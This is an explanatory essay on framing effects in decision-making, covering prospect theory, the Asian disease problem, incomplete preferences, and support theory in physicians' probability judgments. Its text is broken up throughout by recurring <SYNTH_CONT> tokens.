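The unexplained share of the effect varies between experiments. In the experiment with college recruiters, inference could account for nearly all of the effect, provided that people make the same estimates when nobody asks for them. Some of the effect persisted among people who knew basketball well, which implicit recommendations or associations might explain. When students knew that a computer had picked the words, information from the speaker could not justify any of the effect of 0.47 standard deviations, though a habit of inference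 might still have caused it. All of this evidence concerns descriptions of a single thing or a single chance, so it does not show why framing changes people's choices between a sure option and a gamble in the disease problem.

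## Why do people take more risks when outcomes are described as losses?

Prospect theory is the best-known explanation of people's choices in the disease problem. Kahneman and Tversky published it in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options, whether or not they choose well. In this theory, people judge an outcome by how far it is above or below a reference point, which is often what they have now or what they expected. An employee who expected a bonus of $1,000 and gets $600 may therefore feel that she has lost $400.

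A person first pictures the options, including a reference point, and then evaluates that picture. Tversky and Kahneman argue that each additional dollar or life matters less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 seems larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put these ideas into a formula, which Kühberger gives with their median parameter estimates. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the value formula alone produces the reversal in the disease problem.

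People who read about lives saved presumably start from the expectation that all 600 will die, so every survivor counts as a gain. People who read about deaths may start from everybody being alive, so every death counts as a loss. Multiplying each value by its probability gives these results:

| | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −2.25 × 195 ≈ −439 | −2.25 × 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ −2.25 × 186 ≈ −418 |

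The sure programme has the higher value when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble has the higher value when they are described as deaths, which matches what most students chose. The preference reverses because the value function is curved. To someone with this value function, 600 deaths are less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 for certain. The multiplier of 2.25 doesn't affect this, because it applies to both losses and can't change which is larger.

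Any exponent between 0 and 1 gives the same reversal. With exponent a, the sure gain is worth 3^(1 − a) times as much as the gamble, and the sure loss is 1.5^(1 − a) times as bad as the gamble. Both ratios are above 1 when a is between 0 and 1, and when a is 1 the person is indifferent under either wording. The theory is less useful for predicting how many people will switch. Kühberger points out that it has no account of error, so taken literally it implies that everybody will choose the sure gain and the risky loss.

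A reference point can also shift without a change in wording. Tversky and Kahneman imagine someone who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet that could win $140. If he counts from what he has now, he could gain $140 or lose $10, and by the formula he should bet only if his chance of winning is above about 18%. If he counts from what he had that morning, he will end the day either even or $150 down, and he should bet if his chance is above about 6%, slightly below the 6.7% at which the bet breaks even on average. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

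If prospect theory is right, the wording of the disease problem changes whether a person thinks she is facing gains or losses, without changing how she feels about either. Those attitudes may be stable and long-held, but they don't determine which programme she prefers until she has a reference point.

### What the sure option leaves out

Prospect theory assumes that the two versions describe the same programmes, but several psychologists and linguists deny this. Kühberger noticed in 1995 that the problem gives both possible outcomes of the gamble but only half the outcome of the sure programme. Readers learn that 200 people will be saved and have to work out what happens to the other 400. McKenzie and colleagues report that the framing effect disappeared when Kühberger added that 400 people would not be saved.

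Most later experiments agreed, but they were usually small. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran a much larger one with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and read either gain wording or loss wording throughout. DeKay also varied whether each option's description included its good side, its bad side or both. These are the percentages of choices for the gamble, with the descriptions adapted to the original 600 people:

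| Descriptions | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 |
| Both options in full | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| Sure option by its other half ("400 not saved", "200 do not die") | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |
| Gamble without its "nobody" outcome | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Gamble with only its "nobody" outcome | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 |

Full descriptions cut the effect by more than half but did not remove it. Earlier experimenters may have missed the remaining 10 points because they tested too few people.

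Prospect theory has trouble explaining why the gamble's "nobody" outcome matters. Saving nobody is a gain of zero, which the theory's formula values at zero, so mentioning it should make no difference. Yet the usual effect disappeared when DeKay left this outcome out, and tripled when he mentioned only this outcome. DeKay also criticizes the theory for not specifying what people should infer about omitted outcomes.

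These results fit better with theories in which people compare the options in rough terms. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the numbers to their gist. They then prefer "some people will be saved" to "some will be saved or none will", but prefer "some will die or none will" to "some will die". According to the explicated valence account, people notice whether a description mentions something good, something bad or both. In their usual forms, neither theory predicts any effect when both descriptions are complete. DeKay can explain the remaining 10 points by supposing that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". He had not planned this version of the theory, although it also fits the data from his earlier experiment with Dou.

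People are not justified in changing their choice merely because a description is incomplete. Someone who knows that 600 people are at risk and that exactly 200 will be saved can work out that the other 400 will die. The two versions describe different prospects only if she thinks some of those 400 might survive too.

### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

David Mandel argued in 2014 that many readers take the sure programme's figures to mean "at least". On that reading, the sure programme might save more than 200 people when it is described as "200 people will be saved", but can't save more than 200 when it is described as "400 people will die". Someone who takes the gamble's figures as exact, and wants only to save as many people as possible on average, should then choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

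*Rationalising Framing Effects* (Fisher, 2020) describes the three experiments in which Mandel tested this idea. In one, participants answered both versions, with either "exactly" or "at least" in front of the number in the sure option. The framing effect was large with "at least" and absent with "exactly". In another, different people read the two versions of a story about 600 people stranded in a war zone. With the usual wording, 58% chose to save 200 people for certain and 26% chose to let 400 die for certain. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. In the third, Mandel asked people how they had understood the number, and only those who said "at least" showed the effect.

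The 16-point gap with "exactly" was not statistically significant, but Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, so the gap has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with no effect and with one as large as the 32 points he found with the usual wording.

In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated this experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" when he runs the disease problem with his students each year. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting exactly 400 die. Mandel replied that Simmons and Nelson's results did not differ significantly from his own. If so, his experiment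 is weak evidence that "exactly" removes the effect.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also used Mandel's "exactly" wording, and added instructions and questionnaires to make sure people took the numbers as exact. The framing effect persisted. Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, put the German word for "exactly" before the number in the sure option and before the probabilities in the gamble. Their 52 students answered both versions, with other tasks in between, and 51.9% chose the sure option when it was described as lives saved, compared with 34.6% when it was described as lives lost.

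Claus and Walch also question how Mandel measured people's interpretations. In his third experiment, 64% of those who read the usual wording said they had taken the number to mean "at least", but he asked them immediately after they chose, so some may have picked the reading that best justified their choice. In 2022, Claus put other tasks between the choice and the question, and 79% of participants said they had taken the number as exact. These participants still showed a framing effect. Some people probably do read "200" as a minimum, but that can't fully explain the framing effect.

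Fisher asks whether even those people are reading the problem reasonably. Readers are told to assume that the figures are exact scientific estimates, and a speaker who knew that more than 200 people would be saved would normally say so. But an estimate could turn out to be low, and the sure option, unlike the gamble, leaves out what happens to the other 400, so readers might think their fate is uncertain. Linguists also disagree about whether the basic meaning of a number word like "200" is "at least 200". If the reading is a mistake, then on Mandel's explanation people are still making an error, but in understanding the outcomes rather than in weighing them.

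In *An information processing view of framing effects*, Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) eliminated the effect by explaining where the numbers came from. In their version, 600 people have a fatal disease, and there is only enough of a rare cure for 200. Mandel suggests that readers then take "200 saved" to mean at most 200, which makes the sure programme less attractive. A simpler possibility is that the story makes it obvious that saving 200 people means losing the other 400.

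### Sentences that invite different comparisons

Geurts's substitution test suggests that the two descriptions differ in meaning, but that doesn't explain why the difference would lead anyone to gamble. Geurts's 2013 explanation, as Claus and Walch summarise it, is that each wording brings different alternatives to mind, depending on what the sentence implies about other numbers. For example, "more than 200 will survive" implies that more than 100 will, and "fewer than 400 will die" implies that fewer than 500 will. Claus found in 2019 that the framing effect disappeared with these "more than 200" and "fewer than 400" wordings, as Geurts's account predicts. But "exactly 200" has no such implications in either direction, so the framing effects that experimenters find with "exactly" are a problem for Geurts as well as for Mandel.

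In another experiment, Claus and Walch tested the German phrases for "up to" and "at most" on 101 students. Both phrases set the same maximum, so anyone who chose by the range of possible outcomes should have responded to them the same way. Instead, "up to" produced the usual framing effect, and "at most" reversed it. They think this reversal happened because "at most 200 people will be saved" draws attention to the people who won't be.

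People's choices seem to depend mainly on how good or bad the sure outcome sounds. When Kühberger and Gradl had people rate the options separately in 2013, the wording changed their ratings of the sure option but hardly affected their ratings of the gamble. This is more evidence against prospect theory, under which loss wording should make both options look worse. It also suggests that the disease problem may be largely a case of attribute framing, in which people are judging the sure programme.

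### Why information leakage does not yet explain the choice

Information leakage can justify some attribute framing effects, but this justification does not extend to the disease problem, where the speaker describes both programmes by lives saved or both by deaths. If a listener infers from "saved" that a programme will do better than expected, she will infer this about both. If she raises her opinion of each by the same amount, she has no new reason to prefer either.

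Leakage would justify the usual choices only if officials were more likely to describe both programmes by lives saved when the sure programme is better than when the gamble is better. McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence that speakers do this. Sher and McKenzie's committee experiment can't provide that evidence, because most participants described the gamble using both survival and death.

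Perhaps listeners treat the wording as a hint about the sure programme alone, because the gamble's description already includes a good and a bad outcome. The hint would then favour the sure programme when outcomes are described as gains and the gamble when they are described as losses, which is the pattern in people's choices. This explanation would still need evidence that speakers choose their words in a way that makes the hint reliable.

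### Choosing the worse of two pairs

These explanations apply less well to gambles for money. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's games, players have a 75% chance of winning nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they can take either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They must choose before the game starts, so their overall options are a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Of the 85 people who read about the two stages, 74% chose the $30 option, compared with 42% of the 81 who read only the overall chances.

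Another 205 people answered both versions, without playing for money. By Tversky and Kahneman's counts, 104 changed their answers. Of these, 83 took the $30 in the two-stage game and the chance of $45 in the other, and 21 did the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people ignore the first stage because it is the same whatever they choose, and then treat the $30 as certain.

The problem in which people made two decisions at once is even more damaging. In the first decision, 84% of 150 people chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Prospect theory predicts both choices. It gives the sure gain a value of about 124 and the first gamble about 109. Before the multiplier for losses is applied, the sure loss has a value of about −339 and the second gamble about −327.

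Combined, the two choices leave a person $10 worse off than the two rejected options would, whether the person wins or loses. For example, the sure $240 gain reduces a $1,000 loss to $760, which is still more than the sure $750 loss that most people refused.

Tversky and Kahneman repeated the problem for real money with 126 people, dividing the amounts by 50 and adding a third decision so that nobody would lose overall. One participant in ten, selected at random, played the gambles they had chosen. Sixty percent of people chose the worse pair, and 6% chose the better one. The pairs now differed by only 20 cents, so people had little incentive to notice the difference, but they had no reason to want the worse pair.

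This result is harder to excuse than the one in the disease problem, where each student saw only one version and may have been consistent. Here the same person made both choices at the same time, after being told to look at both decisions first. Reading the amounts as minimums is unlikely to explain her choices. It would justify them, since a gain of at least $240 might be larger and a loss of at least $750 might be worse, but hardly anyone would read the amounts that way when the experimenter is about to toss coins and pay out the stated sums. The two pairs also differ in how good they are on average, whereas the two disease programmes do not.

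Tversky and Kahneman accept that people can reasonably act on the first description they encounter, because looking for others takes effort. This is a fair defence of an investor with 50 holdings, but a weaker one of somebody with two decisions on the same page, who only has to add the amounts together.

Yet the problem is weak evidence that people construct their preferences. Everyone who saw the combined figures chose the better pair, and those who chose the worse pair would presumably have done the same if they had seen those figures. They already preferred more money to less, but they made the decisions one at a time and didn't notice that this preference applied. We can call their choices a mistake because the choices conflicted with a preference they had already settled on.

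## Can a person have real preferences that do not settle every choice?

People who chose the worse pair of bets went against their own preference for more money. In the disease problem, if a student takes the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, it is harder to say which preference she has gone against. McKenzie and colleagues argue that there may be none, because her preferences may not rank the two programmes at all. If so, she has real preferences, but they are incomplete.

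### Why invariance presupposes complete preferences

Suppose a person's preferences are complete and transitive, and the wording of a choice tells her nothing relevant. She then either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Exact indifference between complicated options should be rare, just as two stones from a beach rarely weigh exactly the same. So one option is almost always better by her own standards, whatever the wording. If she takes A under one wording and B under the other, at least one of those choices was worse for her.

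This reasoning would let experimenters detect bad choices even when they don't know which job or treatment suits a participant best, as they rarely do. They would only have to check whether her answers agree, which is easy. But without completeness, conflicting answers don't show that she chose badly. If she ranks neither A nor B above the other, and prefers nothing else on offer to either, she can choose A under one wording and B under the other without choosing badly either time.

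McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why rational preferences should be complete. Completeness would require everyone to have an exact price for every object, down to a fraction of a cent. They know of no evidence that people have such prices, and no clear argument that people should.

They give an abstract example of a person who weights one attribute between two and three times as heavily as another. To make it concrete, suppose Priya scores apartments for location and size. A point of location matters to her two to three times as much as a point of size, and she has no more exact weight than that. If w is the weight, an apartment that scores x for location and y for size is worth wx + y. An apartment that scores (5, 5) is therefore better than one that scores (4, y) by

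(5w + 5) − (4w + y) = w + 5 − y.

Priya ranks one apartment above the other only if it comes out ahead for every weight from 2 to 3:

| Other apartment | Lead of (5, 5) if w = 2 | Lead of (5, 5) if w = 3 | Priya's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 1 | 2 | (5, 5) is better |
| (4, 7.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| (4, 7.6) | −0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| (4, 8.5) | −1.5 | −0.5 | (4, 8.5) is better |

If Priya's weight were exactly 2.5, she would be indifferent between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), and the extra tenth of a point would make her prefer (4, 7.6). If her weight is no more definite than somewhere from 2 to 3, that small improvement does not determine which option she prefers.

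If Priya takes (5, 5) when the advertisements mention location first, and (4, 7.5) when the same advertisements mention size first, she has not chosen badly either time. But if an advertisement led her to take (4, 6) over (5, 5), she would have made a mistake by her own standards. The defence therefore implies a limit that experimenters could test, which is that the order of the advertisements should affect her choice only when the apartment scoring 4 for location scores between 7 and 8 for size. Similarly, in the disease problem, if enough lives would be saved for certain, no wording should lead people to choose the gamble.

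According to this defence, people are permitted to follow the wording, but that doesn't explain why they do. A person with no settled preference between the two programmes could just as well toss a coin, so we still need a psychological explanation of why most people move in the same direction. The defence also covers only people who lack such a preference. Someone with a settled preference for the sure programme who takes the gamble after reading about deaths has still made a mistake, and we can't tell how many such people there are from the percentages choosing each programme.

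### Choosing where preferences run out

Priya has to live somewhere, even if she can't rank the apartments. To handle cases like this, *Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) divides the theory of rational choice into two parts. Preference theory covers what a person prefers, including any gaps in her preferences. "Implementation theory" covers the policies she could use to act on those preferences, including what to do when they don't settle the choice.

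Choosing at random can hurt Priya if she does it repeatedly, although doing it once is harmless. Suppose she has the (5, 5) apartment and someone offers her (4, 7.5) in exchange. She can't rank them, so she decides by tossing a coin, and accepts. Someone then offers her (5, 4.8), which she can't rank against (4, 7.5), so she tosses the coin again and accepts. She now has an apartment in as good a location as her first but with less space, so the two swaps together left her worse off, even though she never swapped an apartment for one she ranked lower.

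She could have avoided this by keeping what she had unless an offer was definitely better. She would then have refused the first swap. Or she could have treated her own choices as precedents. After taking (4, 7.5) over (5, 5), she would act as if she preferred it, and so refuse (5, 4.8), which is worse than (5, 5). Following precedents would also explain why people in the anchoring experiments named an arbitrary first price and then kept their later prices consistent with it.

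The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* compares these policies in computer simulations. Each simulated trader held two goods, each with two scores between 0 and 1. A trader preferred one good to another only if the first scored at least as high on both and higher on one, so two randomly drawn goods had no ranking half the time. In each of 50 rounds, a trader could swap one of its goods for a new one. Sher and colleagues gave pairs of traders the same offers but different policies, and ran each comparison a million times. They counted how often one trader's goods were definitely better than the other's.

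Traders who followed precedents often did better than those who chose at random, and never did worse. Traders who kept what they had also often did better than those who chose at random, and did worse only 0.24% of the time. Compared with traders who kept what they had, those who followed precedents did better only 0.34% of the time, and never did worse.

That changed when traders could forget their precedents. With a 1% chance of losing each precedent in each round, traders who followed precedents sometimes did worse than those who kept what they had. With a 10% chance, they did worse much more often, and their lead over the random traders shrank. A precedent has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 rounds at the lower rate, but only about a 0.5% chance at the higher rate. People may so often keep what they have because doing so requires no memory of past choices.

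The simulated traders had far less definite preferences than most people, because they could never accept a small loss on one score for a large gain on the other. We can therefore infer little about real shoppers from the exact percentages. But the example of Priya's two swaps doesn't depend on those percentages. If she follows the wording whenever she has no preference, anyone who controls the wording can lead her through both swaps. So incomplete preferences are a better excuse for following the wording once than for doing it habitually.

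### Do people have such gaps?

To find out whether people have exact prices, Sher and colleagues adapted an earlier study of vague words by Bonini and colleagues. In that study, some Italian participants gave the smallest height that makes a man tall, and others gave the greatest height at which a man is not tall. The averages were 181.5 cm and 160.5 cm. People seemed reluctant to call a man of 170 cm either tall or not tall.

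Sher and colleagues showed 470 undergraduates a picture of a university mug. Each student filled in one of four blanks, and the averages leave out six answers that weren't exact amounts below $50:

| Sentence to complete | Average answer |
|---|---|
| I would sell the mug for any amount above... | $11.23 |
| I would take the money rather than the mug for any amount above... | $9.50 |
| I would take the mug rather than the money for any amount below... | $7.36 |
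| I would buy the mug for any amount below... | $7.02 |

Sellers ask for more than buyers offer, which psychologists call the endowment effect. They usually explain it by loss aversion, because a seller gives up something she owns. But the students in the middle two rows didn't own the mug. If they had exact prices, the two groups should have given the same answer on average, yet their answers differed by $2.14, about half the difference between sellers and buyers.

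Sher and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to commit themselves when they have no preference, whether by trading or by saying what they would choose. Extra attention to the item in the question would not explain the result. If thinking about taking the money made it more attractive, students should have been willing to take less, but they asked for more.

The study doesn't rule out a role for loss aversion. The difference between selling and buying was twice as large as the difference between the two kinds of choice, although this contrast fell just short of statistical significance. The study also doesn't show that the students' values were imprecise, because a student might have an exact price but not know what it is, and leave a margin for error. McKenzie and colleagues likewise distinguish a person whose values don't determine a best option from one whose values do, but who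 can't work out which option it is.

Another approach is to let people avoid choosing. A person who is indifferent between two options has no reason to pay to postpone the choice, because she would be equally happy with either, but someone who can't rank them might. In two experiments with real goods, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (*Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, 2014) made some participants choose and let others postpone the choice for a small cost. People's choices were generally more consistent when they could postpone. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in ordinary experiments comes from forcing people to choose when they would rather not. But people with complete preferences who sometimes make mistakes might also postpone the hardest choices, which would make their remaining choices more consistent too.

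Experimenters can combine these methods with small improvements. Suppose participants may select more than one option, and a random draw decides which of those they get. Priya might select both (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), as an indifferent person would. When the second apartment improves to (4, 7.6), an indifferent person should drop (5, 5), but Priya could still select both. To rule out carelessness, the experimenter would also have to offer her (4, 7.5) and (4, 7.6) together. If she selects only the larger one, she noticed the improvement and cared about it, so her answers reveal a gap in her preferences.

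### What survives every description

If a person's choices depend partly on the wording, we can still look for comparisons that the wording doesn't affect. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking x above y, written xP\*y, only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and however the options are described.

Imagine a health official who can choose between the two programmes in the disease problem and a third programme that saves 100 people for certain. Suppose he would choose as follows:

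| Programmes available | Described by lives saved | Described by deaths | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 200, gamble | Save 200 | Gamble | No ranking |
| Save 200, save 100 | Save 200 | Save 200 | Save 200 above save 100 |
| Gamble, save 100 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble above save 100 |
| All three | Save 200 | Gamble | Both rankings above |

The framing effect leaves him with no settled preference between saving 200 and the gamble, but he still prefers either one to saving only 100. An adviser who knew this could tell him not to save only 100, but would have no basis in his choices for recommending one of the other two options over the other.

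The surviving rankings can never form a circle. Suppose a person ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. If all three were available, a would rule out b, b would rule out c, and c would rule out a, so the person could choose none of them. But people do choose something when they face three options, so at least one of the rankings must be wrong.

The rule even applies to the stamp collector, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when she sees them in pairs. If she takes A when all three are available, then A ranks above B and B ranks above C, but neither A nor C ranks above the other, because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. The remaining rankings don't form a circle, but they aren't transitive.

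Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule settles more comparisons without sometimes overruling what a person chose. Their example is a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are 30. The large display may have overwhelmed him, or he may be better off without jam. Since his choices support both views, the rule leaves strawberry jam and no jam unranked.

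The word "never" lets a single mistake remove a ranking. Someone who prefers x to y but takes y by mistake 2% of the time has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out choices that a person made when she was confused or manipulated. But the analyst then has to justify which choices to leave out, and much of the dispute about framing is over that question. If the analyst leaves out nothing and considers every conceivable situation, perhaps very few rankings will remain.

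Bernheim and Rangel designed the rule to guide policy and deliberately avoid saying what goes on in people's minds. The surviving rankings therefore don't prove that a person has incomplete preferences. Suppose Priya has an exact weight whenever she reads an advertisement, but the wording can set it anywhere from 2 to 3. She would prefer (5, 5) to (4, 6) under every wording, but her ranking of (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) would depend on the wording. Exactly the same rankings would survive if her weight were instead a fixed range from 2 to 3. In analysing the anchoring experiments, Bernheim and Rangel likewise treat the anchor as changing how heavily a person weights one good.

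An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by keeping the wording the same and slightly improving the second apartment. If the wording gives Priya an exact weight, there should be a sharp point at which she switches from one apartment to the other. If her weight is a range, a slight improvement should often leave her as undecided as before.

### Macbeth's two rankings

Imprecise weights are only one source of incomplete preferences. A person can also have two sets of values that give clear but opposite answers, and no principle for deciding between them. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie use the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay to support his mother or leave to fight the Nazis. He should stay by the standards of a good son but leave by those of a good citizen. Describing his choice in terms of family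 or country might affect which standards he applies.

Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that a person can rationally rank the same two acts in opposite orders while knowing that they are the same acts. In Shakespeare's play, Macbeth can become king by murdering King Duncan, who is his kinsman and his guest. According to Bermúdez, Macbeth would rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution, but would rather fulfil his double duty to Duncan than murder the king. Macbeth knows that taking the throne means murdering Duncan and that fulfilling his duty means backing away.

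Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, sets out Bermúdez's argument that some reasons move people only under a particular description, so a person who tries to think about the act neutrally may lose sight of them. Bermúdez thinks holding both rankings can be a reasonable response to a complicated situation, provided the descriptions are consistent with each other and free of false beliefs.

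Macbeth is unlike most participants in framing experiments, who see one description and may not think of the other. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez doesn't explain simple risky-choice framing effects this way. But participants who compared both versions of the disease problem and still thought it reasonable to answer them differently might be a little like Macbeth.

Several critics reply that Macbeth's two rankings are not both preferences about what to do. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that people like Macbeth know that both descriptions apply to the same outcome, neutrally understood. This makes it hard to justify confining their preferences to the outcome as described. If Macbeth can recognise that there is only one killing, he can ask whether he prefers it, all things considered, to leaving Duncan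 alive.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, treats such rankings as preferences that hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea isn't inconsistent if he turns down an expensive, watery cup of coffee. Lau applies this to Agamemnon, another of Bermúdez's examples, who must either sacrifice his daughter to a goddess or fail his fleet. He can prefer failing the fleet to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, and still judge that he should sacrifice her in this case. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly object that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes.

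A new description can also remind someone of a reason she had overlooked. Bermúdez suggests that a person can resist a small immediate reward by thinking of the larger, later one as "having successfully resisted" temptation. Lau replies that resisting was part of the later outcome all along, so if resisting matters to her, she had undervalued that outcome. The new description would then have corrected a mistake, and she would have no reason to keep her old ranking of the two rewards alongside the new one.

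Dohrn asks what evidence could show that Macbeth has both preferences. Macbeth kills Duncan deliberately, which suggests he prefers to, and his reluctance might be only a conflicting wish. Bermúdez takes Macbeth's remorse as a sign that the other preference persists, but Dohrn answers that Macbeth might feel remorse because his preference changed after the murder or because he still has the conflicting wish.

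The critics argue persuasively that Macbeth's rankings could be partial preferences, one based on ambition and one on duty, but it doesn't follow that he has an overall preference. Lau assumes that Agamemnon can take everything into account and reach an answer, but perhaps nothing in Agamemnon's values determines how much a daughter's life counts against a fleet. Dohrn follows the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in suggesting that someone like Macbeth is indifferent if neither act is better overall. But if Macbeth were indifferent, a slightly richer kingdom would settle the matter. It would hardly do so for a man torn between ambition and duty, so he is better described as having no overall ranking.

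### How much does this concede to the construction view?

Incomplete preferences can be determinate. There is a fact about whether Priya prefers (5, 5) to (4, 6), and it is also a fact that she has no preference between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5). Her attitude can stay the same while her choices change with the wording. Like the $10 to $20 valuation of the hat, her attitude existed before anyone asked but isn't precise enough to settle every comparison.

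But on this view, Slovic's main point still holds for the comparisons that a person's preferences leave open. If Priya says she prefers (5, 5) to (4, 7.5), she can't be reporting a preference she already had. Sher and McKenzie accept something like this when they write that incomplete preferences arising from conflicting values "must be completed in the act of choice".

Even then, she might simply pick an apartment without constructing a preference. The difference is hard to observe. If she later refuses to swap, she may have come to prefer her apartment, or she may be following a policy of keeping what she has. A person who always follows her own precedents will behave much like someone who formed a preference the first time she chose.

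*Economics without Preferences* (2025), by the economist Michael Mandler, argues that one set of incomplete preferences can explain all of a person's choices over time. Mandler complains that behavioural economists risk making their theories impossible to refute by supposing that a person has a separate preference at every decision. His own approach faces a similar danger if we infer a gap in someone's preferences whenever they are inconsistent. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the gap in some other way, such as by testing whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice, and then check that wording changes choices only within the gap.

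If it is implausible that Priya has an exact weight of 2.5, it is hardly more plausible that her range of weights runs from exactly 2 to exactly 3. There may be no fact about whether she prefers (5, 5) to an apartment that scores (4, 7.01), just as there may be no fact about exactly how tall someone must be to count as tall. Some of her preferences would then be indeterminate after all, but she would still determinately prefer (5, 5) to (4, 6).

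How much this defence saves depends on how wide the gaps in a person's preferences are. The two groups choosing between money and a mug differed by only about $2, but if gaps explain the anchored prices for the cordless keyboard, a typical student's preferences must have left a range of about $40 unsettled. Such a student could still have refused to pay $500 for the keyboard and valued it above the trackball, but almost any price a shop was likely to charge would have fallen inside the gap.

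## Do framing effects also undermine the attribution of beliefs?

The argument that people construct their preferences might extend to beliefs, because estimates of an event's probability also change with how the event is described. However, facts constrain a doctor's estimate of how likely a patient is to have appendicitis, since the patient either has it or doesn't, more than they constrain what a student with no settled price for a keyboard pays for one. The student can pay $20 or $50 without making a mistake.

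In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 physicians at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old actress who comes to the emergency department after 12 hours of pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half the physicians estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list with appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease added. All of them knew that she had only one condition and that their figures should add up to 100%.

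"None of the above" on the short list covers the same possibilities as the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list combined. Physicians who saw the short list gave it an average probability of 50%, but those who saw the long list gave the equivalent options a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

### Probabilities that attach to descriptions

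Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had already proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In most theories of probability, a person's confidence attaches to an event, so it can't depend on how anyone describes the event. In support theory, it attaches to the description. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability that A is true and not B, when exactly one of them is:

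P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory also assumes that support tends to grow when a description lists the parts of an event. For example, "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" has at least as much support as "homicide", and at most as much as its two parts have in total when a person assesses them separately. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them pay more attention to ones they already had in mind.

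Suppose a patient faces four possible outcomes, each with a support of 1. Someone estimating the probability of one outcome compares it with "anything else" and gives that vague alternative only half the combined support of the other three outcomes, 1.5 instead of 3. She then judges the outcome 40% likely, since 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. If she judges all four this way, her answers add up to 160%.

Redelmeier and colleagues found a total close to this among 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%, give or take 30 points. The physicians can hardly have forgotten that a patient might die sooner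 or live longer, so a failure of memory explains this result less easily than the one at Stanford.

When there are only two possibilities, the formula implies that the probabilities people give them add up to 100%, because P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1. When 149 medical students considered the same patient, those who estimated the probability that he would survive his hospital stay said 78% on average, and those who estimated the probability that he would die said 21%. So the words "survive" and "die" change how people rate a treatment, but they need not change people's estimates of what will happen.

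The response scale might produce some of this agreement. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000) argues that people who divide 100 points between two hypotheses are more likely to weigh the evidence for both. But numerical scales don't explain the excessive totals for longer lists. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports such totals for medical cases whether participants answered on a verbal scale, a numerical scale or a combination of the two.

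The 164% total in Tel Aviv combined answers from different people, but Koehler and colleagues found the same kind of excess within individuals. They told 115 people at Stanford that certain college students each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants then judged the probability of each major from one course the student had taken. In the instructions, the researchers pointed out that giving one major 35% means giving the other three a combined 65%. Only seven participants had totals of 100% or less.

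The estimates for the four majors added up to more when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit all of them, than when it was physics or French literature, which fit none of them well. The total should stay at 100% even when the evidence favours every possibility, but participants seem to have raised their estimate for each major without lowering the others enough.

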